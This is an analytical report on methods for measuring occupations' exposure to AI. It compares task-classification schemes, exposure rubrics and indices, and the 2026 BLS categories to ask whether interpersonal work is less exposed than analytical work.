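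| Non-routine manual tasks | Physical work that needs dexterity and adaptation on the spot | Truck driving, cleaning, complex repairs |
| Interpersonal thinking tasks | Non-routine thinking work that fundamentally involves influencing, leading, persuading or strategically engaging with others | Negotiation, team management, consulting, selling |
| In-person care and service tasks | Non-routine manual work centred on care, service or assistance, requiring physical presence, emotional labour or direct personal interaction | Caregiving, food service, hairstyling |

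Splitting the interpersonal category separates hairdressing from contract negotiation, which is helpful because a chatbot can't cut hair. But counselling, an example in the original prompt, is no longer in either list. Emotional labour appears only in the definition of the manual category, and the definition of interpersonal thinking tasks is about influence and leadership. A model could plausibly put a therapist's work with couples in either category.

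Bouquet and Sheffi write that they explicitly instructed the model to classify tasks as people would have understood them before personal computers, business software, the internet and modern robots. This is a sound precaution, since if a task counted as routine because software now does it, a finding that routine tasks are easy to automate would be true by definition. But the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction, and when they discuss the results, they describe the labels as reflecting "a modern task context". It is therefore unclear how independent the labels are of what computers can now do.

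The model must choose one category even when a task belongs to two. For example, farm labour contractors "direct and transport workers to appropriate work sites", which is partly management and partly driving. The prompt's only guidance on borderline cases is to consider the job title. Using a single label loses the information that a task involves two kinds of work, which a composite score can record.

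### From labels to shares of a job

To describe an occupation, Bouquet and Sheffi weight each label by how often workers perform the task. O*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it. The researchers convert the answers into times per year: 1 for yearly, 4 for quarterly, 24 for monthly, 104 for weekly, 260 for daily, 780 for several times a day and 2,080 for hourly or more. A task's average frequency is then

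times per year = share of workers who do the task × average frequency among those who do it

Suppose 80% of workers in an occupation do a task, half of them daily (260 times a year) and half twice a week (104 times a year). The average frequency is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. Dividing this by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the task's share of the job. Adding up the shares of the tasks labeled interpersonal gives the occupation's interpersonal share.

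Bouquet and Sheffi publish full figures for farm labour contractors, which illustrate the effect of the weighting. Of the occupation's seven tasks, supervising contracted employees makes up 24% of the work, employing foremen 18%, paying wages 17%, providing food and water 15%, recruiting workers 13%, supplying tools 7%, and directing and transporting workers 6%. If the model labels supervising, employing foremen and recruiting as interpersonal, the interpersonal share is about 55%. A simple count would give three tasks out of seven, or 43%.

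The calculation's weak point is that it treats every occurrence of a task as equally long, because O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. For example, a worker might take a five-minute call every hour and hold a two-hour counselling session at the frequency counted as weekly. Over a year, the 2,080 calls would take about 173 hours and the 104 sessions would take 208, but the calls would get 20 times the weight. This could seriously understate interpersonal work that happens in long sessions, such as therapy and teaching.

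Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by recalculating the shares with non-routine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. These results are fairly reassuring about the balance between routine and non-routine work. But the test lengthens analytical and interpersonal tasks by the same factor, so it can't detect an error in the balance between those two.

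The study's sample of 290 occupations covers about 65% of US labour input. Routine thinking tasks account for 26% of the work in these occupations, analytical tasks for 23%, interpersonal thinking tasks for 22%, in-person care and service tasks for 5%, and other manual work for the rest.

### Agreement with the older composites

To check the labels, Bouquet and Sheffi compared each occupation's task shares with older scores that build on the 2003 and 2011 measures. They matched 216 occupations and gave larger ones more weight. The correlation was 0.77 for interpersonal thinking tasks, 0.68 for analytical tasks and only 0.31 for in-person care and service tasks.

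| Category | Weighted correlation | Unweighted correlation | Occupations with none of this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal thinking tasks | 0.77 | 0.62 | 18.5% |
| Analytical tasks | 0.68 | 0.57 | 8.3% |
| Routine thinking tasks | 0.45 | 0.47 | 6.0% |
| In-person care and service tasks | 0.31 | 0.30 | 73.6% |

The two methods share about 60% of their variation for interpersonal thinking tasks, 47% for analytical tasks and 10% for in-person care, based on the squares of the weighted correlations. The difference between the first two may not mean much, because a chart in the same paper gives an R² of 0.58 for analytical tasks, which would make that correlation about 0.76.

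The strong agreement on interpersonal tasks is less surprising given that the 2011 composite is mostly about guiding subordinates and coaching people, and the prompt's examples include team management. Both methods should find a lot of interpersonal work in managers' jobs, but that doesn't show whether they would agree about a receptionist's. Comparing whole occupations can also hide labeling errors, since a task that the model mislabels as interpersonal may offset another that it mislabels as analytical.

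The correlation for in-person care is low partly because almost three quarters of occupations have no tasks with this label, while the older scores give nearly every occupation some value. The older scores vary among occupations that all score zero on the other measure, which keeps the correlation from being high. Even so, a study could easily get a different answer depending on which of these measures of care work it uses.

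Bouquet and Sheffi suggest that the correlation on routine thinking tasks is low because office work has changed more than manual work since the period the older scores describe, and because the task statements are recent.

Composite scores and task shares also differ in a way that correlations don't reveal. A job can have high composite scores for both analytical and interpersonal work, and in Deming's data the two usually rise together. Task shares have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for one kind of work means a smaller share for another. A hospital manager whose job demands a lot of both might score well above average on both composites but have shares of 45% and 45%. A regression on composite scores tests whether jobs that require more interpersonal work are less exposed, while a regression on task shares tests whether jobs are less exposed when interpersonal work makes up more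 of the worker's activity and something else, such as bookkeeping or assembly, makes up less. With task shares, the answer depends heavily on what that other work is.

### The same eight activities under three schemes

The table below places eight activities in Pew's skill families, Bouquet and Sheffi's task categories and the EPOCH groups. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the scheme's definitions. The other placements are based on skills, tasks or occupations that the researchers name.

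| Activity | Skill family | Task category | EPOCH group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening and speaking | Fundamental | Depends on the task they are part of* | Empathy* |
| Writing for others | Fundamental | Analytical, if legal writing | Empathy* |
| Teaching | Social | Interpersonal* | Empathy |
| Explaining a diagnosis | Fundamental* | Analytical or interpersonal* | Empathy* |
| Selling | Social* | Interpersonal | Empathy or presence* |
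| Answering routine customer questions | Fundamental or social* | Routine thinking | Presence* |
| Managing staff | Managerial | Interpersonal | Hope |
| Caring for a patient in person | Social* | In-person care and service | Presence |

Teaching and selling are the only activities that count as clearly interpersonal throughout. Explaining a diagnosis is harder to place because it depends on medical reasoning, and the prompt gives medical diagnosis as an example of analytical work. If a task statement reads "diagnose conditions and explain them to patients", the model has to give the whole task one label. Small differences in O*NET's wording could therefore move a substantial part of a doctor's job from one category to the other.

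Writing is also hard to classify. A reply to an angry customer and a legal brief both address other people, but the reader's feelings matter much more in the reply. Pew's scheme puts both under writing, whereas a task label could separate them if the task statement mentions the customer. Whether researchers count such writing as dealing with people matters considerably because language models work mainly with text.

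### How sorting can create a gap in exposure

The prompt classifies repetitive customer service as routine, which affects any later comparison of exposure between analytical and interpersonal tasks. The interpersonal category loses some of its most easily automated tasks before exposure is measured. The analytical category loses its easiest tasks too, because data entry and bookkeeping also count as routine. The effect on the gap between the two categories depends on how much the removed tasks differ from those that remain.

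In an invented example, ten tasks involve people and ten involve data. Four tasks in each group are routine and have an exposure score of 0.9. The other six score 0.3 in the people group and 0.6 in the data group.

| | Tasks involving data | Tasks involving people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten tasks | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Average over the six non-routine tasks | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

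Excluding the routine tasks widens the gap by two thirds, even though each task is as easy or hard for AI as before. Both figures are correct, but they cover different sets of tasks. The larger gap applies to people who negotiate, persuade or lead, so it shouldn't reassure call-centre workers.

Economists had good reason to treat the bank teller's work as routine in 2003, when computers needed explicit rules. The line between routine and non-routine work is less useful for language models, which can answer a customer's question without a rule written for it. Neither version of the prompt has a category for routine interpersonal tasks, so scripted conversations are grouped with bookkeeping. Such a category would let researchers see how much of the gap comes from contact with people and how much from the absence of a script.

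Pew's families can have a similar effect, because the social family leaves out speaking and listening, the skills closest to what a chatbot does. Loaiza and Rigobon chose EPOCH's capabilities because they believed AI lacked them, so the effect is stronger there. All three schemes therefore make interpersonal work look somewhat safer than a plain count of tasks that involve other people would. A researcher can measure this effect by running the same comparison twice, first excluding routine customer service and ordinary conversation from the interpersonal group and then including them.

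## How exposure scores treat dealing with people

Exposure scores also depend on how researchers classify conversation. They can treat it as language, which AI handles well; as a social ability, which many researchers thought AI lacked; or as work that requires someone to be physically present. The same job can therefore rank near the top of one exposure list and near the bottom of another.

### The halved-time test

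Most current scores derive from the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The rubric sorts tasks into four classes using the earlier test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes at equal quality. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 applied it to descriptions of tasks and activities from O*NET.

| Class | Meaning | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time | 0 |
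| E1 | A general-purpose chatbot can halve it on its own | 1 |
| E2 | A chatbot could halve it only with additional software or access to a firm's systems | δ |
| E3 | AI could halve it only by reading or producing images | δ |

A task's score is then

β = E1 + δ × (E2 + E3)

where each class counts as 1 if the task belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The integration weight δ is usually ½. For a whole occupation, the three terms become shares of the job. Suppose a benefits manager spends 30% of the week on writing that a chatbot can speed up (E1), 40% on negotiations that would need additional software (E2) and 30% on work in E0. The job scores 0.3 + (½ × 0.4), or 0.5. It would score 0.3 if δ were 0 and 0.7 if δ were 1. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle which is right, because δ expresses how much credit to give a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet.

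This choice affects a large share of the economy. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks. With software built around the model, the figure rose to between 47% and 56%. In the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. Up to 49% had at least half exposed when the raters also counted additional software and other kinds of generative AI.

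The rubric measures how much of a worker's time AI saves, which suits writing better than conversation. AI may halve the time it takes to write a court evaluation, but a 50-minute therapy session still takes 50 minutes if AI takes the notes. If the client talks to a chatbot instead, the therapist spends no time, but the rubric doesn't cover that case well because it was written for workers who complete the task with AI's help. A score of zero for counselling means that AI doesn't make counsellors much faster, so clients might still switch to a chatbot. Raters also have to judge whether quality would stay the same, which is hard when part of what a client wants is another person's attention.

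Raters using the 2023 rubric were instructed to choose E0 if a task required a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration. Low exposure scores for such tasks therefore partly reflect that instruction.

### Older scores based on abilities and patents

Before chatbots became common, researchers had to compare jobs with a collection of narrower AI systems. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the best-known index of this kind in 2021. They asked survey respondents how closely ten AI applications, such as translation, image recognition and speech recognition, related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. Adding up the answers for the ten applications gives each ability an exposure value. An occupation's score is an average of these values, weighted by how much the job relies on each ability:

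occupation's score = sum of (ability's exposure × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

O*NET's 52 abilities are cognitive, psychomotor, physical or sensory, and none is social. The closest to dealing with people are oral comprehension, oral expression, speech recognition and speech clarity. Negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness are in O*NET's separate list of skills, which the index doesn't use. The index therefore scores a negotiator on abilities such as reasoning, understanding speech and speaking, all of which overlap with what AI applications do.

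Office jobs that consist mostly of talking tend to score high on the exposure index. A care aide scores lower because the job involves lifting and moving people; the index can't account for comforting them. Since the index doesn't measure social ability, it can't be used to test whether social ability protects a job.

Songül Tolan and colleagues included dealing with people in another 2021 study. They linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, including "mind modelling and social interaction", the ability to work out what others think and act on it. They then linked the abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use, and measured how much research activity each benchmark attracted.

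This method can score interpersonal work, but it measures how much attention researchers give an ability rather than how well AI performs it. An ability can score low because AI is bad at it or because few people have built tests for it. This difference became important once developers trained language models on huge amounts of general text, because these models can reply sensibly to an angry customer even if nobody has built a benchmark for calming people down.

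Other researchers measured exposure using patents. Michael Webb (2020) compared verb-noun pairs in AI patents, such as "diagnose disease", with pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A job gets a higher score if its tasks share more pairs with the patents. The research institute RAND (2023) sorted 40 years of patents by type of technology. Patents on speech recognition and language processing matched jobs that involve communication, writing and active listening, while patents on planning and control matched jobs in business and finance.

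RAND's result goes against the idea that AI mainly threatens analytical work, since listening and communicating are central to many interpersonal jobs. But a patent shows only that someone thought an invention was worth protecting. The invention may not work or ever be sold. Matching patents to tasks by their words also works poorly for conversation, because a patent for a counselling chatbot might describe "generating a response to user input", which shares no words with "counsel couples".

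Task ratings by people and language models have largely replaced these scores, but the new ratings have much in common with the old ones. Eloundou and colleagues found that earlier measures of exposure to technology, together with wages, explained 60% to 72% of the variation in their own measure. Employment projections staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics first used Felten's scores and later updated them with Eloundou's. Felten's index is still one of five inputs to the Bureau's 2026 exposure categories.

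### The IMF's adjustment for shielded jobs

In 2023, Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs it would mostly help. They kept Felten's index as the measure of exposure and added a second score, θ, for "complementarity". It combines eleven O*NET work-context ratings with the amount of preparation a job requires. The ratings include face-to-face discussion, public speaking, physical proximity, responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of an error. The idea is that society will probably want a human in charge where such conditions are common, even if AI could do much of the work. Their adjusted score is

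adjusted exposure = exposure × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

where θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. As an invented example, take a clerk and a judge who both have an exposure of 0.8. The clerk's θ is 0.4, the judge's is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.3. The clerk's adjusted exposure is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and the judge's is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. AI is equally capable of doing both jobs in this example, so the whole difference comes from the adjustment.

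This adjustment is a reasonable way to write down an assumption about which jobs society will protect. But using the adjusted scores as evidence that dealing with people protects a job would be circular. Face-to-face contact raises θ, and a higher θ lowers adjusted exposure, so jobs with more contact will tend to look safer even if contact makes no difference in practice.

A fair test needs an outcome that isn't calculated from θ, such as unadjusted exposure, actual AI use or employment. Even then, θ is a poor measure of interpersonal work, because a job can score high for reasons unrelated to dealing with people, such as the serious consequences of a pilot's errors.

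### The 2026 re-rating

Mouchel and colleagues re-rated all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O*NET with a rubric updated for 2026. The original rubric was written for a chatbot that produced text, while the new one is written for an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage email and calendars with the worker's permission. The agent still has no physical sensors, no body and no custom connection to a firm's internal systems.

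The new rubric is more explicit about what doesn't count as exposed, even though it assumes a more capable system, which might be expected to raise exposure across the board. A task belongs in E0 if more than half of the work is physical or depends on "in person human interaction" that text or actions in a browser can't replace. E0 also covers speeches and giving instructions when "real time interpersonal dynamics" are the main constraint. Drafting a speech may be E1, but delivering it is E0 if delivery takes up most of the time.

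Other forms of interpersonal work can count as exposed. The rubric's examples of E1 include outlining a negotiation strategy, and its examples of E2 include a tool that suggests live replies to customer service agents while retrieving the customer's account. The rubric therefore mainly separates live interaction from interpersonal work that people can prepare in advance or do through software.

Seven reasoning models from six developers rated the tasks, and anyone can download all seven. For each task, a model received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, plus six O*NET ratings of the occupation's working conditions, including how often workers have face-to-face discussions. It then broke the task into two to five parts. The instructions required it to choose a label based on the parts that take the most time. This rule stops a small piece of paperwork from making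 a whole task look exposed.

The researchers released two versions of the scores. The uncalibrated version is a simple average of the seven models' ratings. The calibrated version weights the models differently so that the combined score fits observed use of Claude more closely. The table below shows where calibration moved some tasks.

| Occupation | Task, shortened | 2023 class | 2026 class |
|---|---|---|---|
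| Lawyers | Present cases to judges and juries | E2 | E0 |
| Compensation and benefits managers | Negotiate bargaining agreements | E2 | E0 |
| Chiropractors | Advise patients about treatment | E2 | E0 |
| Phlebotomists | Explain how they will collect a sample | E1 | E0 |
| Flight attendants | Announce delays and descent | E1 | E0 |
| Lawyers | Prepare legal briefs and file appeals | E2 | E1 |
| Market research analysts | Gather and analyse data on competitors | E2 | E1 |

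The two entries for lawyers show the pattern within a single job, where writing the brief became more exposed and speaking to the jury became less exposed. Overall, 41% of the tasks that the 2023 scores put in E2 dropped to E0, while 18% rose to E1. Of the tasks that were in E1, 21% dropped to E0. Mouchel and colleagues note that many of these involve reporting, announcing or explaining, and take time because the worker has to be present.

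Some occupations' scores changed sharply. They fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for general paediatricians, and rose from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts and from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals. The researchers describe this as a shift in exposure from clinical, physical and interaction-heavy occupations to legal, financial and analytical ones that involve a lot of documents.

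### How much of the shift comes from the rubric

The re-rating is weaker evidence that dealing with people protects a job than it first appears, because the models used a rubric that classes most live, in-person interaction as unexposed. One model rated a neuropsychologist's task of providing "education or counseling to individuals and families" as E0 on the grounds that it required in-person presence and real-time interaction, and reported that none of the news and research passages were relevant. This rating mostly repeats the rubric's rule. It also depends on the counselling happening in person, although the task statement doesn't specify this and counsellors can work by video.

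The additional context lowered the average uncalibrated score by a third. The average was 0.465 when the models rated tasks without the passages, the working conditions or the instruction to split up the task, and 0.311 with all three. The 2023 average was 0.348, so the new rubric and models produced higher scores than the old ones only without this context.

Mouchel and colleagues added and removed the three parts together, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from telling the models that workers in an occupation often meet face to face. Because the articles cover office work much better than in-person work, the researchers treat a low score in physical and low-wage jobs as a lack of documented uses for AI rather than as evidence that the work is safe from AI. No human experts checked a random sample of the new labels.

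Data on Claude use provide a partial check on the labels. Among tasks rated E2 in 2023, 26.2% of those the models raised to E1 show some use, compared with 13.6% of those that stayed at E2 and 12.5% of those lowered to E0. This suggests that the models were right to raise the first group, but the tasks they lowered were almost as likely to show use as those they left unchanged. The re-rating was much better at identifying analytical and document work that people already do with AI than work they don't.

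Several of the apparent mistakes are on tasks that involve other people. People use Claude for help with recommending products to customers, preparing and delivering chemistry lectures, and interviewing people and keeping track of their answers. All three tasks are E0 in the calibrated scores, and all seven models gave the interviewing task that label. The labels could still be right, because someone can use AI for part of a task without halving the time it takes. But an E0 label is a poor guide to whether people use AI at all. Of the 1,288 tasks with some Claude use, 304 are E0 in the calibrated scores and 159 in the uncalibrated scores. The uncalibrated scores are better for studying interpersonal work, because a chatbot's records show little of what people do when they negotiate or teach aloud.

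Work rated E0 can still be lost to technology other than chatbots. The re-rating moved the telephone operator's task of watching a switchboard and making connections from E1 to E0, and a chatbot wouldn't help an operator press buttons faster. But the Bureau projects that employment of telephone operators will fall by nearly 28% by 2035 as companies use automated phone systems, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

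### What the integration weight does to the count

How much the two sets of ratings differ on live conversations depends on the integration weight, δ. Presenting a case to a jury was rated E2 in 2023 and is now rated E0, so its score fell from δ to 0. That is no change if δ is 0, and a drop from fully exposed to not exposed if δ is 1.

This choice can reverse the economy-wide comparison between the old and new scores. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

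| Integration weight (δ) | 2023 scores | 2026, uncalibrated | 2026, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 count rises more than thirteenfold from top to bottom, because those scores put so many tasks in E2. The new ratings are less sensitive to δ because the models that produced them more often rated AI as already able to speed up a task by itself, and less often assumed that future software would do so. Someone interested in exposure today has good reason to prefer a low δ, while someone planning a ten-year training programme might reasonably choose a higher one. An estimate of how many workers are exposed to AI means little without the value of δ used to produce it.

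### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' four categories

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five existing measures into official categories of low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the method. Three of the measures are theoretical: Felten's index, Eloundou's scores, and ratings that Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues produced by having GPT-3.5 apply Eloundou's framework. The other two come from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

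The five measures have different scales, so the Bureau converts each one into percentile ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations that score below it. The Bureau then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two ranks based on use. A clustering algorithm uses these two medians to sort all 831 occupations into four groups. The Bureau estimated missing ranks for 75 occupations.

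Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90 from Felten, 0.60 from Eloundou and 0.65 from Eisfeldt, and ranks of 0.85 and 0.75 from the two records of use. The theoretical median is 0.65 and the usage median is 0.80. Felten's rank could rise to 0.99 without changing either median. Because the other two theoretical measures share a framework, their ranks will often be close together, and the theoretical median will then be close to them whatever Felten's rank is. Anthropic's measure also uses Eloundou's scores to filter its tasks. Three of the five measures therefore depend on that framework's treatment of in-person work, so the categories are based on fewer than five independent measures.

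The categories are also relative, so if AI became twice as good at every job, the ranks would stay the same. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" group. The Bureau's theoretical measures assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, so they don't reflect recent advances in speech and language processing, which matter for work that consists of talking. According to TechInformed, the Bureau expects advances in this area to let computers handle more customer service conversations.

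Jobs that involve dealing with people appear at both ends of the exposure scale. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists customer service representatives and personal financial advisors among the Bureau's examples of very high exposure, and dental hygienists and firefighters among its examples of low exposure. Financial advisors and dental hygienists both spend much of their time with clients or patients and have to earn their trust. But advisors mostly give information and advice, while hygienists also have to do hands-on work such as cleaning teeth.

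These are only a few examples, so they can't show where interpersonal jobs fall on average. They suggest that physical work separates the Bureau's categories more clearly than contact with people does. The low ratings are probably more reliable than the high ones. Nordqvist reports that the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven exposure measures in February 2026 and found strong agreement that plumbers had minimal exposure, but less agreement about jobs rated near the top.

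## Do analytical tasks score higher than interpersonal ones?

Analytical tasks score higher, but not by much. On a scale from 0 to 1, they average about 0.12 more than interpersonal thinking tasks when the integration weight (δ) is ½. The gap between all thinking tasks and all manual tasks is about 0.46. How physical an occupation's work is is therefore a better guide to its exposure score than how much of the work involves other people.

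### The gap in millions of workers

Both figures come from Bouquet and Sheffi's published totals. They divided each occupation's workforce among its tasks, using the task shares and six categories described earlier. They then matched each task to the exposure class that GPT-4 gave it in 2023. A full-time worker represents 2,080 hours of work a year, so two people who each work half that count as one. A task that makes up 10% of an occupation with 500,000 full-time workers counts as 50,000 workers. The sample adds up to 83.6 million full-time workers.

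| Kind of task (millions of full-time workers) | E0: not exposed | E1: chatbot alone | E2: needs added software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 3.071 | 2.708 | 13.250 | 19.029 |
| Interpersonal thinking | 6.026 | 1.048 | 11.439 | 18.513 |
| Routine thinking | 3.982 | 8.462 | 9.429 | 21.873 |
| In-person care and service | 3.698 | 0.232 | 0.555 | 4.485 |
| Other non-routine manual | 10.525 | 0.009 | 0.146 | 10.680 |
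| Routine manual | 8.575 | 0.098 | 0.302 | 8.975 |

Bouquet and Sheffi don't turn these totals into average scores, so the averages below are a new calculation from their figures. Each one is

average score = (E1 + δ × E2) ÷ (E0 + E1 + E2)

For analytical tasks at δ = ½, this is (2.708 + 6.625) ÷ 19.029, or 0.49.

| Kind of task | δ = 0 | δ = ½ | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
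| Interpersonal thinking | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Routine thinking | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| In-person care and service | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| All thinking tasks | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| All manual tasks, including care | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Analytical tasks score higher than interpersonal ones at every δ, by 0.09 at δ = 0, 0.12 at δ = ½ and 0.16 at δ = 1 (before rounding). But 70% of analytical work and 62% of interpersonal work is in E2, so both averages depend heavily on δ, which sets how much credit AI gets for software that firms would still have to build. Raising δ from 0 to 1 adds 0.70 to the analytical score, more than five times the gap at δ = ½.

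The formula also applies the same weight, δ, to both kinds of work, although software that helps with negotiation may be harder to build than software that helps with forecasting, or people may be less willing to accept it. If analytical tasks keep a weight of 0.5, raising the weight for interpersonal tasks to 0.7 eliminates the gap between their scores, while lowering it to 0.3 doubles the gap.

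Routine thinking tasks have the highest average score at δ = ½, 0.17 above the average for analytical and interpersonal thinking tasks combined. That gap is larger than the one between analytical and interpersonal tasks. So the scores still differ more by whether someone could write down the rules for a task, the distinction economists drew in 2003, than by whether the task involves other people. At δ = 1, however, analytical tasks score slightly higher than routine ones.

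Bouquet and Sheffi describe unexposed work (E0) as disproportionately manual and non-routine interpersonal. Their totals support this for manual work, which makes up 64% of E0 but only 29% of all work. The two interpersonal categories together aren't overrepresented, at 27% of E0 and 28% of all work. In-person care is overrepresented in E0, but interpersonal thinking work is underrepresented.

Weighting tasks by pay instead of labour hardly changes the comparison. Analytical tasks then average 0.51 and interpersonal thinking tasks 0.39. This calculation assumes the same rate of pay for every task in an occupation, so it can't show whether the exposed parts of a job are more valuable than the rest.

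### How well the label predicts a task's score

The figures below are the other measures of prediction introduced earlier, calculated from the same totals with δ = ½. They treat each full-time worker's worth of a task as one observation.

| Comparison | Difference in averages | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical and interpersonal thinking tasks | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| All thinking tasks and all manual tasks | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

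Whether a piece of work is analytical or interpersonal explains only about 5% of the variation in exposure among work of these two kinds. In a random pair with one piece of each kind, the analytical piece is in a more exposed class 36% of the time and a less exposed class 15% of the time. In the other 49% of pairs, both pieces are in the same class, usually E2. The AUC uses only the order of the classes, so it is the same for any δ between 0 and 1.

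The label might explain more of the variation between whole occupations, but the difference between the two categories partly cancels out in jobs that contain a lot of both kinds of work, such as a manager's or a doctor's.

### What could widen or close the gap

Sampling error is small. The estimate of 11.4 million workers' worth of interpersonal work in E2, for example, has a standard error of about 0.2 million. More uncertainty comes from how people and models sorted the tasks and rated their exposure.

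The sorting prompt probably exaggerated the gap between analytical and interpersonal scores by classifying some customer service as routine, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The totals don't show how much customer service was classified this way. Raising the interpersonal average to 0.49, however, would require moving about 4.5 million workers' worth of routine E1 work into that category, more than half of all such work, and even more if data entry and bookkeeping also went back to the analytical category. Moving 3 million workers' worth of average routine work, slightly more than the number of customer service representatives in the country, would narrow the gap only to 0.09.

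Adding in-person care to interpersonal thinking work instead widens the gap to 0.17, with a combined average of 0.32. A study that puts nurses' aides and negotiators in one "social" category will therefore find more protection than one that covers only negotiators, and the extra protection may come from the physical part of care.

Random sorting mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it is, because they mix the two categories. If one task in ten in each category belonged in the other, the true gap would be about 0.16.

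The exposure labels are harder to check. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human raters chose the same class about 66% of the time. The correlation between their scores was 0.59 at δ = ½ but only 0.22 when the score counted E1 alone. The low correlation for E1 is a problem because analytical tasks are labelled E1 much more often than interpersonal ones, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between them at δ = ½.

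Both the human raters and the model tended to get "stuck" on some interpersonal tasks. These included meetings and negotiations, where AI might help only if several people changed their habits, and counselling and decisions, where a rule or norm calls for human judgement or empathy. A rater might choose E2 for a negotiation when thinking about what the software can do, but E0 when thinking about what the other side would accept. The rubric leaves this choice open, so the interpersonal average partly reflects how raters made it.

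More recent labels would probably widen the gap between analytical and interpersonal tasks, since the 2026 re-rating moved many live conversations from E2 to E0. If a third of the interpersonal work in E2 moved to E0 and the analytical labels stayed the same, the interpersonal average would fall to 0.26 and the gap would be 0.23. That is still only half of the 2023 gap between thinking and manual tasks.

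### Which skills go with exposure

Eloundou and colleagues also tested which skills go with exposure. They took the human ratings of each occupation's exposure and regressed them on the importance of eleven skills, namely the ten that O*NET calls basic skills plus programming. Each skill runs from 0 to 1, so a coefficient is the predicted difference in exposure between an occupation at the bottom of the scale and one at the top, if the two are equal on the other ten skills. These are the coefficients at δ = ½:

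| Skill | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.62 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.47 |
| Writing | +0.47 |
| Active listening | +0.21 |
| Mathematics | +0.16 |
| Speaking | +0.13 |
| Active learning | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | −0.15 |
| Critical thinking | −0.20 |
| Learning strategies | −0.21 |
| Science | −0.23 |

These results don't follow the split between analytical and interpersonal work. Listening and speaking, which are central to most interpersonal jobs, are associated with higher exposure. So are programming and mathematics, but science and critical thinking are associated with lower exposure. The split looks more like one between handling language or code and other kinds of thinking.

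The paper concludes that occupations requiring science and critical thinking are less likely to be affected by current language models. The regression doesn't fully support this, because jobs that need more critical thinking usually need more reading and writing too, and the positive coefficients on those skills outweigh the negative one on critical thinking. An occupation that scores 0.1 higher on all three skills has a predicted exposure about 0.07 higher. One that scores 0.1 higher on all ten basic skills has a predicted exposure 0.06 higher, even though half of those skills have negative coefficients.

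Few jobs differ in critical thinking but match on the other ten skills, so the negative coefficient on critical thinking depends heavily on unusual jobs and on the assumption that the skills' effects are additive. In the same study, average exposure rises from 0.06 in occupations that need little or no preparation to 0.47 in those that typically need a bachelor's degree, then falls to 0.43 in those that need a master's degree or more. If critical thinking matters more in jobs that need more preparation, as seems likely, it probably correlates positively with exposure when the other skills aren't controlled for.

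Some coefficients also change sign with δ. The one for mathematics is −0.13 at δ = 0, when only E1 counts, and +0.16 at δ = ½. Since the score at δ = ½ is the average of the scores at 0 and 1, the coefficient at δ = 1 must be about +0.45. (The paper prints 0.787, apparently the reading comprehension figure placed one row too high.) In 2023, raters apparently thought that a chatbot alone was of little use in mathematical jobs but that additional software would make a large difference.

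A bigger limitation for studying interpersonal work is that the regression leaves out all six skills that O*NET classes as social, such as social perceptiveness and negotiation. It therefore can't show whether social skills are associated with lower exposure, and the omission can distort the coefficients on listening and speaking.

Suppose each point of listening raises exposure by 0.40, each point of social perceptiveness lowers it by 0.30, and occupations one point higher on listening tend to be 0.6 points higher on social perceptiveness. A regression that leaves out social perceptiveness would give listening a coefficient of 0.40 − (0.6 × 0.30), or 0.22. That is almost exactly the published figure, but the regression would give the same result if listening had an effect of 0.22 and social perceptiveness had none.

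### Skills in the most exposed jobs

Pew Research Center found that 48% of US workers in the most exposed jobs were in jobs where analytical skills are most important, compared with 26% in jobs where social skills are most important. The shares were 59% for fundamental skills, 34% for managerial skills and 2% for mechanical skills. The five shares add up to 169%, so many jobs count under more than one type of skill.

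These figures don't show how likely a social or analytical job is to be highly exposed, because the chapter doesn't report how common each kind of job is in the whole workforce. If social skills were also most important in the jobs of 26% of all workers, those workers would be as likely as anyone else to be highly exposed. If the share were 40%, they would be much less likely.

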